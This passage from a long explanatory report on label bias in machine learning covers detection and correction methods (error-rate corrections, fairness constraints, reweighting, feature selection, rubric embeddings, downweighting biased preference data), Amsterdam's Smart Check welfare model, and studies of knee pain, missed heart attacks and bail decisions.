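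When every woman's outline was too small, the estimated shortfall dropped from 6.1% to 2.9%, even though twice as many outlines were wrong. The model had learned the smaller outline as normal for women, so its predictions differed from the labels less often. Parikh and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and think the method suits cases where only some of a group's labels are wrong.

Results on real images were harder to interpret. In photographs of skin lesions, the method flagged 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers changed anything. This could mean that annotators were less careful with darker skin, or that lesions are harder to outline on it.

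The team also tried to remove the bias with a model that learns each group's outlining style, then draws every outline in the style of the group with the better labels. When half of the women's outlines were too small, this cut the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.5. When all of the women's outlines were too small, it cut the gap from 21.0 points to 8.9. But someone has to specify which group has the better labels. When this choice was automated, based on which group's labels the software could fit more easily early in training, the gap fell only from 21.0 points to 16.1. The team recommends that experts check the choice.

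The other study, *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026), estimated how much each training example contributes to a model's mistakes on test images. In a set of handwritten fours and nines, the researchers relabelled a random fifth of the nines as fours. At one cut-off, the method flagged almost 90% of the changed labels and 0.4% of the others. They also tested it on chest X-rays, marking a fifth of the patients who had fluid around the lungs as not having it, but these changed labels stood out much less. They suggest that the approximations needed for a larger network may be part of the reason.

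The errors in this study were random within a class, so it tested an easier problem than the clinic's. The method also starts from test images the model got wrong, and test labels from the same clinicians would not reveal those mistakes.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's city government rebalanced its training data to remove bias and then tried the model on real applicants. The model, Smart Check, was meant to choose which welfare applications to investigate, a job caseworkers did. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that analysed the model, reports that the city admitted the training labels were open to subjective interpretation.

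The city wanted wrongful investigations to fall equally on different groups. In a first test, staff re-investigated past applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

Caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. This may be an example of the bias reversal Rambachan and Roth described, since the model learned only from cases the city had chosen to investigate.

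The city responded by reweighting the data. Among people whose cases had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among people whose cases had not merited investigation. This kind of adjustment assumes an answer to the two-worlds question. In the clinic, weighting each recorded illness by 1.25 in group B and 0.83 in group A, with small opposite changes for everyone else, would bring both recorded rates to 15%. The comparison between the groups would then be right in World 1 but wrong in World 2.

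After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost equal shares of wrongful flags. The city stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and chose applications better than staff did.

In a pilot between June and August 2023, Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 new applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but Smart Check led to more than before, and these were hardly any more likely to find a problem. The city ended the project that November.

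According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person also reviewed each application in the pilot. But Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison with caseworkers relies on figures from before the pilot.

The pilot was also small. If the model had wrongly flagged 135 of 800 men and 165 of 800 women, the ratio would be 1.22, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 18. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, because more than half of the training cases had merited investigation and far fewer new applications did. It does not offer a similar explanation for the reversed bias. Reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants may have changed, but in either case the balance the city achieved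 on one set of cases did not last.

The reweighting had side effects even before the pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants, a comparison the city had not checked. In all these figures, a flag counted as wrongful if the city's own staff judged the case not worth investigating, so the figures would not reveal a prejudice that those staff shared.

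### Information from outside the records

Curation can remove label bias when somebody adds information that the original labelling process did not produce. Suppose the clinic's hospital has a reliable test for the disease and gives it to 50 randomly chosen people in group B whom the records list as healthy. In World 1, 80 of the 880 people listed as healthy are ill, so the chance that all 50 test negative is below 1%. In World 2, all 50 will test negative. The hospital can therefore tell the two worlds apart with 50 tests, which it could not do with a million more records from the same clinicians.

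A test like this is an independent outcome because the clinicians don't decide its result. A second opinion can also count as one if the person giving it knows more or has more time than the first labeller, such as a rater who gets an hour and access to a library instead of three minutes. Asking the same clinicians to look again would not help.

Facts about how the labels were produced, such as which patients were tested or where officers patrolled, can also help estimate and correct for error rates. A well-supported assumption about the target is useful too. For example, evidence from other countries might support the assumption that the disease is equally common in both groups. Parikh and colleagues' method needed an assumption of this kind about which group had the better labels.

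The new information also has to cover the cases the labellers got wrong. Teams often save money by checking only the labels that software flags. In the blood-marker example, a hospital that retested only the flagged patients would find the 20 people clinicians missed in group A but none of the 80 they missed in group B.

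## Can the bias be corrected by modelling how the labels went wrong?

Suppose the hospital in the clinic example finds out that its clinicians record 60% of the ill people in group B as ill. It can then estimate the true rate of illness without relabelling anyone. The records list 12% of the group as ill, and those people make up 60% of the true cases, so the true rate is 12% divided by 0.6, or 20%. If the hospital wrongly believes that its clinicians catch 80% of cases, the same calculation gives 15%, and nothing in the records will show that this is too low.

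Every statistical correction for label bias requires an assumption about how the labelling process turned Y\* into Y. These assumptions differ in how strong they are and in how much error they cause when they are false.

### Dividing out known error rates

Solving the equation for a perfect learner for the target gives

P(Y\*=1|X) = (P(Y=1|X) − f) / (r − f)

where r is again the share of true cases that the clinicians record, and f is the share of healthy people they record as ill. The table applies this to the clinic, where f = 0.

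| Assumed share of cases recorded | Corrected rate, group A | Corrected rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% in both groups | 18% | 12% |
| 75% in both groups | 24% | 16% |
| 90% in A, 80% in B | 20% | 15% |
| 90% in A, 60% in B (correct) | 20% | 20% |
| 90% in A, 40% in B | 20% | 30% |

The second row uses the true overall rate at which clinicians recorded illness, 300 of the 400 ill people. It gets the total right but leaves group A's predicted risk at 1.5 times group B's, the same ratio as in the uncorrected records.

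Developers can also build the correction into training. Natarajan and colleagues worked out how in 2013, and Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, extend their method. Let ℓ(q,1) be the ordinary penalty for predicting q when the label is 1, and ℓ(q,0) the penalty when it is 0. The corrected penalties are

recorded as ill: [(1 − f) · ℓ(q,1) − (1 − r) · ℓ(q,0)] / (r − f)

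recorded as healthy: [r · ℓ(q,0) − f · ℓ(q,1)] / (r − f)

In group B, the first becomes [ℓ(q,1) − 0.4 · ℓ(q,0)] / 0.6 and the second is just ℓ(q,0). Now take somebody who is truly ill. Clinicians record them as ill 60% of the time and as healthy 40% of the time, so their average penalty is

0.6 × [ℓ(q,1) − 0.4 · ℓ(q,0)] / 0.6 + 0.4 × ℓ(q,0) = ℓ(q,1)

This is the penalty a correct label would have produced. On average, the model trains as if it had the true labels.

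The correction makes the data noisier, because both formulas divide by r − f. If clinicians recorded only one ill person in ten, the correction would magnify chance fluctuations in the records tenfold.

The rates must also hold for everyone they are applied to. Suppose half of group B has typical symptoms and half has unusual ones, and 20% of each half is ill. Clinicians record 90% of the typical cases and 30% of the unusual ones, which still averages 60%. So 18% of the typical half and 6% of the unusual half are recorded as ill, and dividing both by 0.6 gives 30% and 10%. The group's average is correct at 20%, but the model wrongly rates people with typical symptoms as three times as likely to be ill as people with unusual ones.

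### Where the error rates come from

A developer needs two known facts to work out the two unknown rates. Guerdan and colleagues call these facts anchors. One kind is a type of patient who certainly doesn't have the disease. Any illness recorded for these patients must be a mistake, so the share of them recorded as ill is f. Another is a type of patient who certainly has the disease, perhaps because a biopsy confirmed it. The share of these patients recorded as ill is r. A third is the true rate of the disease in the whole population, which separate studies sometimes estimate, as they have for undiagnosed heart attacks.

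A common shortcut is to assume the first two kinds of patient exist and read f and r off the model's lowest and highest predictions. Suppose the patients in group B whom a model can most clearly identify as ill are only 80% likely to be ill. Clinicians record illness in 60% of those who are ill, so the model's highest prediction is 48%. Using 48% as the detection rate gives an estimated illness rate of 25% for the group, when the true rate is 20%.

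Guerdan and colleagues tested corrections on data from a health insurance lottery in Oregon, flipping some of the outcomes to create errors. The highest true risks were about 85% and 81%, depending on whether people had won the lottery, so nobody was certain to have the outcome. Corrections that assumed somebody was certain to have it did poorly, while those that used the known overall rate and a patient with no risk did well. The researchers could tell which corrections worked because they had the original outcomes, which a developer with only biased labels would not have.

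Published research can sometimes supply the rates. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, cite an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Their model assigns each person an unobserved level of severity rather than applying a flat rate to each group. In the model, people have diabetes if their severity is above one threshold and are diagnosed if it is above a second, higher one, which is set higher for the uninsured than for the insured. Mild cases are therefore the most likely to go undiagnosed.

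The data came from a national survey that also measured blood sugar, so the result could be checked. Models trained on diagnoses alone underestimated diabetes risk, and including insurance status made the underestimate worse for uninsured people. The corrected model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the true outcomes. This is probably the best demonstration of the approach on real labels, though the thresholds had to be set using evidence from outside the diagnoses.

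Their approach also works with a range instead of a single rate. If the hospital thinks its clinicians catch between 50% and 80% of the cases in group B, it would estimate a true rate between 15% and 24%. That range may be too wide to settle how many appointments group B needs, but it is better than a precise figure based on a guess. Mikhaeil and colleagues are much less hopeful about crime, where they think predictions based on arrests will always depend on the modeller's prior beliefs about offending.

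### When the decision changes both the illness and the record

The error rates may depend on what the hospital did. Guerdan and colleagues re-examined the care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied, in which medical cost stood in for medical need. Among patients outside the programme, this proxy wrongly classed 37% of those without high needs as high-need and missed 39% of those with high needs. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%. Closer supervision probably generates more bills, so a high cost is weaker evidence of need among enrolled patients.

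The programme is also supposed to make people healthier. A hospital choosing whom to enrol wants to know what would happen to each patient without it, and past enrolment changed both the patients' health and the label. To deal with both at once, Guerdan and colleagues:

1. keep only the past patients who received one decision, such as not being enrolled;
2. give more weight to the kinds of patient who seldom received that decision, so that the remaining patients resemble everyone;
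3. train on them with the corrected penalty, using the error rates for that decision.

This requires every kind of patient to have had some chance of receiving either decision. The data must also contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

In simulations with 60,000 cases and five combinations of error rates, the method was 73% to 75% accurate when the researchers supplied the true error rates. A model trained on the true outcomes reached 77%. A model with error-free labels that ignored the effect of past decisions reached only about 61%, so fixing the labels alone was not enough.

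When the method had to estimate the error rates, its accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%. In two of the five combinations, this was worse than accounting for past decisions without correcting the label errors. The simulated data satisfied the anchor assumptions exactly, so real data could easily be harder.

### Fairness constraints as a repair

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate if the labels are biased in certain ways, although researchers often describe fairness as reducing accuracy. The constraint, called equal opportunity, requires the model to flag the same share of the recorded positive cases in each group.

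Suppose a second clinic has 1,000 patients in each group, and half of each group has a raised blood marker. In both groups, 80% of the patients with the marker are ill, and so are 20% of those without it. Clinicians record every ill patient in group A but miss a random half of those in group B.

| Rule | Share of recorded cases flagged, A and B | Errors against the records | Errors against the truth |
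|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the marker in A, nobody in B | 80%, 0% | 450 | 700 |
| Flag the marker in both groups | 80%, 80% | 550 | 400 |
| Flag nobody | 0%, 0% | 750 | 1,000 |

Ordinary training produces the first rule, because only 40% of group B's patients with the marker have a recorded illness. That rule violates equal opportunity. Among the rules that satisfy it, flagging patients with the marker in both groups makes the fewest errors against the records, and it is also the best rule when judged against who is actually ill. It satisfies equal opportunity because the clinicians missed ill people at random, which makes the recorded cases in group B a fair sample of all the ill people there, so the rule flags 80% of those cases too.

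The theorem assumes that the best rule flags the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both, with its mistakes spread evenly. Let η be that error rate and s be group B's share of the data. If missed cases are the only fault in the labels, the constraint recovers the best rule when

(1 − s)(1 − 2η) + s[(1 − η)(2r − 1) − η] > 0

In the second clinic, the left-hand side is 0.2. If group B made up 80% of the patients, the left-hand side would be −0.04, and constrained training would produce a model that flags nobody. The bias is easier to correct when the disadvantaged group is small, because most of the labels then come from group A, whose labels are reliable. When group B is at most a quarter of the data, the constraint works for any detection rate above zero, as long as η is below a third.

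*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extends the proof to other kinds of data and error. The result still holds only if the best rule is fair on the true labels.

Equalized odds, a slightly stricter constraint, would exclude the best rule here because it also requires equal false alarm rates. Among patients recorded as healthy, the best rule flags 20% in group A (100 of 500) and 40% in group B (300 of 750), because the sick patients whom clinicians missed are counted as false alarms.

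Now suppose the clinicians missed nobody, and the marker is a weaker sign of illness in group B, where 40% of people with it and 10% of people without it are ill. The records are the same as before, so constrained training chooses the same rule. That rule now makes 350 mistakes in group B, 300 of which are healthy people being flagged, whereas flagging nobody would have made 250. As with the two worlds in the original clinic, the developers cannot tell from the records alone which situation they are in.

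### Reweighting towards equal groups

Amsterdam's reweighting is one of several methods that change how much each case counts. Blum and Stangl analyse a simple version, which gives recorded cases in group B more weight until their share matches group A's. In their model, this works when missed cases are the only problem, but it can fail when people are also missing from the data.

Suppose group B has 300 ill and 900 healthy people. Clinicians record half of the ill people as healthy, and two-thirds of the healthy people never enter the dataset. The dataset then contains 600 people, and 150 of them, a quarter, are listed as ill. If a quarter of group A is ill too, the groups' recorded illness rates already match, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half of group B's ill people have the wrong label. Equal opportunity can still recover the best rule.

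Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, give a more general method. They assume that the true labels satisfy some chosen definition of fairness. They also assume that the labellers tried to be accurate, so that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. From this they derive

true probability of a label ∝ recorded probability × e^(λc)

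where c comes from the definition of fairness and λ sets the size of the correction. Developers start with λ = 0, train a model and measure how far it departs from the definition. They adjust λ, recompute the weights and train again, until the model meets it. The labels themselves stay as they were, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage, since a court might treat altered labels as falsified data.

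If fairness is defined as equal rates of illness, the method multiplies group B's recorded odds of illness in the original clinic by about 1.27 and divides group A's by the same number. This gives both groups a rate of 14.7%, but the true rate is 20%. The assumption about well-meaning labellers implies that they recorded too much illness in group A to balance too little in group B, but they recorded too little in both.

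Jiang and Nachum report that their method classified more fairly than standard approaches on several benchmark datasets. This shows that the weights can enforce the chosen definition of fairness, but not whether that definition was true of the people in the data.

### Leaving a feature out

Developers commonly give a model every feature they have and expect the useless ones to have little effect. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can make predictions of the target worse when the label is a proxy for it. They advise dropping a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, its correlations with the recorded label and with the target have opposite signs.

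The main example is neighbourhood. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another, and the people the courts assess average six offences a year in both. Two of these people, one from each neighbourhood, were each arrested twice last year. Past behaviour only partly predicts future behaviour, so assume that each person's number of offences moves halfway back to the average.

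| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences those arrests suggest | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests learns the last row and rates the person in the heavily policed area as riskier, even though that person will probably commit fewer offences. A model without neighbourhood gives both people the same score, which is also wrong, but less so. Yet this second model would do worse when tested against later arrests.

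With known arrest rates, dividing arrests by them works better than dropping the feature, since 2.5 / 0.5 and 1.75 / 0.25 give the correct five and seven offences. In a simulation built on this example, Mikhaeil and colleagues found that their model of the labelling process did better than regressions with and without neighbourhood, provided they gave it roughly the right parameters.

Developers can calculate how a feature correlates with the recorded label, but they need another source for its correlation with the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending. Dropping neighbourhood from the model helped if people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, but keeping it was better if they offended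 sufficiently more. The arrest data were consistent with both assumptions.

In health care, researchers could measure something closer to the target. They used a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data to train two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and enrolled more Black patients. Past spending mainly helps to predict future spending, including the part that has little to do with illness.

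### Features chosen by experts

Dropping features one at a time is impractical when the input is documents, because developers usually convert text into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers that captures much of the text's content, but no single number means anything on its own. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested the effect of training a model on embeddings and biased scores.

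They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by adding about b points to each man's score and subtracting about b points from each woman's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. To measure a model's bias, they used a language model to produce a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and other cues, and compared the predicted scores. For a model that learns the labels perfectly, they prove that

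gap in predicted scores = gap when trained on the true scores + 2b × d

Here d is the average difference between the two versions in the probability that the applicant is a man, given the embedding. If the embedding contains no information about gender, d is 0 and the injected bias cannot affect the predictions. If it reveals gender completely, d is 1 and the predictions reflect all of the bias.

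For standard embeddings, d was 0.91 and the gap with true scores was −0.64, slightly favouring women. A male advantage of b = 1 should therefore put men 1.18 points ahead, and b = 2.5 should put them 3.91 ahead. The measured gaps broadly followed the formula. When the top 20% of applicants by model score were admitted, the share of women fell to almost zero at b = 2.5, and the average true score of those admitted also fell.

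Isley and colleagues compared three common remedies:

- **Redaction** removes names, pronouns and similar cues before the software makes the embedding. The male and female versions become identical, so the test shows no bias. But a model could still rank a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman 81% of the time, using subtler signs. The injected bias could still travel through those signs.
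- **Orthogonalization** strips each number in the embedding of its correlation with gender. This pushes admissions towards the applicants' gender mix, which penalises women if they are better qualified on average.
- **Marginalization** averages the predictions for the male and female versions. It also removed the small advantage that women had with true scores, which seems to have made up for information missing from the embedding, so the model admitted too few women.

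Their own method instead restricts the prediction model's inputs. They worked with the admissions staff to draw up 396 measures that mattered to a decision, covering areas such as coursework, grades, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each measure, and the prediction model used only those scores. The gap between male and female versions was close to zero at every level of injected bias. Of the methods they compared, this one also admitted the most gender-balanced classes with the highest true scores.

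The embedding model predicted the biased labels better than the rubric model did, but it predicted the true scores less accurately. The same was true of a model given both the rubric and the embeddings. As in the first clinic, a developer who compared the models by their scores on the biased labels would have rejected the rubric model, even though it was the best at predicting the true scores.

The experiment favours the rubric in two ways. The staff who scored the applications also helped write the rubric, so it contains what their scores depend on. The injected bias depended only on gender, which the rubric leaves out. When the researchers instead rewarded applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, the rubric still passed the male–female test, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew. The rubric recorded each applicant's degree,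 so the model could learn to overvalue it. At St George's, a rubric of exam grades and references would probably have stopped the penalty for a non-European name, but not a prejudice about which schools produce good doctors.

### Was Amazon's hiring tool trained on biased labels?

Amazon built an internal hiring tool that marked down résumés containing words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Isley and colleagues point out that unbiased labels could have produced this penalty, though the usual explanation is that the tool learned from biased hiring decisions.

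Their argument starts from the gap of −0.64, which appeared before they added any bias. A model's predictions change with an applicant's apparent gender whenever the features that reveal gender also help predict the score. That can happen because the labels are biased, or because gender is a proxy for something relevant that is missing from the features.

Suppose a job requires a programming language that 40% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants know. Fair assessors give five points for knowing it, but the software fails to extract it from résumés. Men then score one point higher on average for a reason that is missing from the model's input. The model will deduct up to a point for words that indicate the applicant is a woman, even if she knows the language.

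Isley and colleagues offer this as a possible cause but do not claim it happened at Amazon. Relabelling old decisions would help with biased labels, but a penalty caused by a missing feature would remain until somebody added the feature.

### Discounting preferences that look biased

Raters' choices between chatbot replies have no detection rate to divide by, but a developer can trust some choices less than others. The usual formula for fitting a reward model has room for this. It contains a number that researchers call the rationality parameter, normally fixed at 1. Writing it as w,

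P(a preferred to b) = σ(w × (reward of a − reward of b))

A low w means that the choice says little about which reply is better. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set w separately for each choice. A language model estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

w = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which w falls to a half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.7 gets a w of 0.12, and one with D = 0.3 gets 0.88. Three suspect choices then pull the reward model less strongly (3 × 0.12 = 0.36) than one trusted choice pulls it the other way. The judge assesses the reply that the rater chose, not just the question, so the method keeps the choices of raters who saw through a misleading question.

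The researchers tested this on questions written to trigger known biases. In a famous example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers created the labels themselves, without human raters, and usually made the biased answer the preferred one. They then measured how often the trained chatbot answered correctly.

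| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, fixed w | Correct answers, adjusted w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the chatbot answered 42.4% correctly. Ordinary training on mostly biased labels left it with almost no correct answers, while the adjusted version raised its accuracy above that starting level every time.

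The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it identified more than 85% of the time, the adjustment raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points. For the four types that it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used a small set of correct answers to choose k and θ, and to reverse the judge's verdicts on types of bias where it was consistently wrong. The method therefore uses a little outside information to adjust many labels. If the judge favoured confident answers as the raters did, it would give full weight to their worst choices.

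Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the approach by citing long-running psychological experiments on when people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, where probability theory determines the right answer, but much less convincing when a rater prefers a warm reply to a blunt one.

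## What is gained by training on outcomes that the human process did not decide?

Statistical corrections for label bias need at least one fact from outside the records. If developers can measure the target another way for enough people, they can train on that measurement directly, and the original labellers' mistakes have no obvious way to affect the label. But the new measurement may have its own faults, and it often covers only the cases that someone in the old process chose to act on.

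### Knee pain

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, a wearing of the joint, from 0 to 4 on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Causes outside the knee, such as stress, might explain this, or the grade might miss damage inside the knee. A network trained to imitate radiologists could not show which explanation is right.

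In 2021, researchers trained a network mainly to predict patients' reported pain from their knee X-rays. The 4,172 patients, who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, had answered a questionnaire that scores pain in each knee from 0 to 100. The researchers set aside 1,295 of these patients for the final test. Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average. The radiologist's grade accounted for 9% of this gap, which was still 9.7 points among patients with the same grade. The network's prediction accounted for 43%, leaving a gap of 6.1 points among patients with the same prediction.

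| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share accounted for by radiologists' grade | Share accounted for by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The researchers found that the network's predictions tracked pain among people of the same race, income and education, and did so better than the radiologists' grades within each group. A network that only identified Black patients from their X-rays and predicted more pain for them could also shrink the racial gap without finding anything wrong in the knee, but its predictions would not track differences in pain among patients of the same race.

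An experiment with less diverse training data is stronger evidence. The researchers trained one network without any Black patients and five others on equally large sets that included Black patients but left out other patients. The first network accounted for roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grades did. The other five averaged 4.9 times as much as the grades did. The first network cannot have learned to associate Black patients' knees with pain, so some of the improvement very likely came from changing the label. The rest required Black patients in the data. Black patients may have more of some kind of damage that the other networks learned to detect, or those networks may partly have learned to recognise Black patients. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

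Radiologists don't decide how much pain a patient reports, so in that sense the label is independent of them. But it measures the joint only indirectly. Two people with identical knees may report different pain because one sleeps badly or uses the questionnaire's scale differently. These differences belong in the label if the target is suffering, but they are errors if the target is damage that a surgeon could repair. The network can learn these errors only if they correlate with something visible in the X-ray.

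The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades, so the network is a poor guide to any one person's pain. Nobody knows which features of the knee it uses. The researchers calculated that replacing the grades with its predictions would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they neither observed how surgeons decide nor tested whether the extra patients would benefit.

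### Heart attacks that doctors did not test for

Everybody in the knee study had both an X-ray and a pain score, but emergency doctors get a definitive answer about a heart attack only for patients they choose to test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019 working paper, revised 2023), Mullainathan and Obermeyer tried to learn about the untested patients too, using records of 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked hospital. They use "heart attack" to mean a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. A cardiologist checks for one by threading an instrument into the arteries, sometimes after a less invasive stress test.

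Many medical models learn to predict a doctor's reading of a scan or trace. Obermeyer and Mullainathan, in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, want AI to learn "from nature, not humans". Their model used 16,405 facts available when a patient arrived to predict whether a test would find a blockage. The label still depends partly on doctors' decisions, since they counted a test as positive if the patient later had a stent (a tube that opens the artery) or bypass surgery. A cardiologist who performs these procedures too readily would make testing look more useful than it is.

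Doctors tested patients on 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of these tests led to treatment. When the researchers divided tested patients into ten groups by predicted risk, about 1% of tests led to treatment in the lowest-risk group and 55% in the highest. They estimated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common limit for cost-effectiveness. Judging the doctors was fairly easy because every tested patient had a result.

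Untested patients were harder to assess. Doctors tested only 38% of visits in the highest-risk group, but they may have had good reasons not to test the rest. They could see how a patient looked and read the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, but the model had neither kind of information. If its predictions were accurate, testing the high-risk untested patients would have produced 2,738 more positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same portion of the data. But adding ECGs to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of the patients who had one on file, including all of the highest-risk untested patients among them. A model trained only on tested patients therefore overestimated the risk of untested patients, through the same kind of selection that produces bias reversal.

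Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and late heart attack diagnoses supported by a blood test among untested patients in the 30 days after their visits. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% had one of these events, while clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk is above 2%. This group made up 0.15% of untested patients, or roughly 100 visits in the test data, so the figure comes from about 15 events. The two highest-risk groups together cover several hundred visits and had a rate of 8.3%, which is stronger evidence that doctors were missing high-risk patients.

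Doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in many of the high-risk patients they left untested. If they had recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment, they would normally still have ordered an ECG and a blood test for heart damage, which are cheap and safe. Adverse events occurred in 4.3% of the high-risk untested patients who had no ECG and in 6.6% of those who had no blood test.

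The third piece of evidence is a natural experiment. Some hospital shifts test more patients than others, and patients don't choose their shift, so this variation in testing is close to random. The researchers compared shifts, adjusting for the hour, the day and each patient's predicted risk. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. Among the highest-risk patients, it was associated with a death rate over the following year that was about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third, lower.

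That fall looks too large to come from testing alone. In the working paper's example, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the shifts that tested most and a 16.8% chance on those that tested least. That is about three extra tests per 100 patients, and only about half of tests in this group find a blockage. Even if every blockage found would otherwise have been fatal, the extra tests could prevent fewer than two deaths per 100 patients. The mortality estimate may compare more extreme shifts than the example does, or chance may have inflated it. High-testing shifts may also care for heart patients better in other ways, but low-risk patients showed no benefit, which makes generally better care a less likely explanation.

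Mullainathan and Obermeyer cautiously estimate that the hospital should drop 62% of its tests and add new ones equal to 16% of the current number. A model trained on doctors' decisions could not have produced this advice.

Some of the adverse events are diagnoses, so if a patient's second doctor also missed the heart attack, or the patient went to another hospital, the event is absent from the data unless the patient died. Deaths came from Social Security records, which do not depend on whether anyone suspected a heart attack. The working paper gives a death rate of 3.3% in the highest-risk group. Obermeyer's *Where machine learning fits into health and economics* gives 5.6%, citing the article's published 2022 version. The higher figure fits better with the working paper's statement that about a third of the events were fatal.

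The same approach works for strokes. In their Florida study, Philip and Ozkaya used patients' later hospital visits to infer which of 1.37 million emergency visits were due to a stroke. Doctors had missed 28% of strokes in Black patients and 16% in others, so r was 72% and 84%. But here too the better label is a later diagnosis. If half the patients with missed strokes never came back, the true number of missed strokes would be twice the number found, and if Black patients were less likely to come back, the real gap would be wider than measured.

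Death certificates depend less on doctors' judgment. Obermeyer describes a newer model that predicts sudden cardiac death from ECGs, using 401,765 traces linked to death records. Doctors had not previously suspected a risk in 81% of the people the model placed at high risk. A death won't go undiagnosed, but a doctor or coroner still decides whether to record the cause as cardiac, and may do so more readily for somebody with a known heart condition.

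### Defendants whom judges release

If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses this as its main example. The problem is worse than a shortage of data, because judges presumably jail people partly for reasons that are not recorded in the file. For example, a jailed defendant may have threatened a witness in the courtroom but look identical on paper to someone who was released.

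Differences between judges help fill the gap. In New York City, the court assigns cases to bail judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release many more than others. The figures below are invented. "Misconduct" means missing court or being arrested again before trial.

| Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 70% | 20% |
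| 80% | 23% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 100% (no such judge) | 29% |

Defendants released by lenient judges have higher misconduct rates because they include riskier people. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. That judge's misconduct rate would be close to the true rate for all defendants, because few outcomes would be missing. No such judge exists, so they estimate the rate by extending the trend among the most lenient real judges, as in the last row. This assumes that the trend continues. If the last tenth of defendants were much more dangerous than the trend suggests, 29% would be too low, and the records of released defendants would not show the error.

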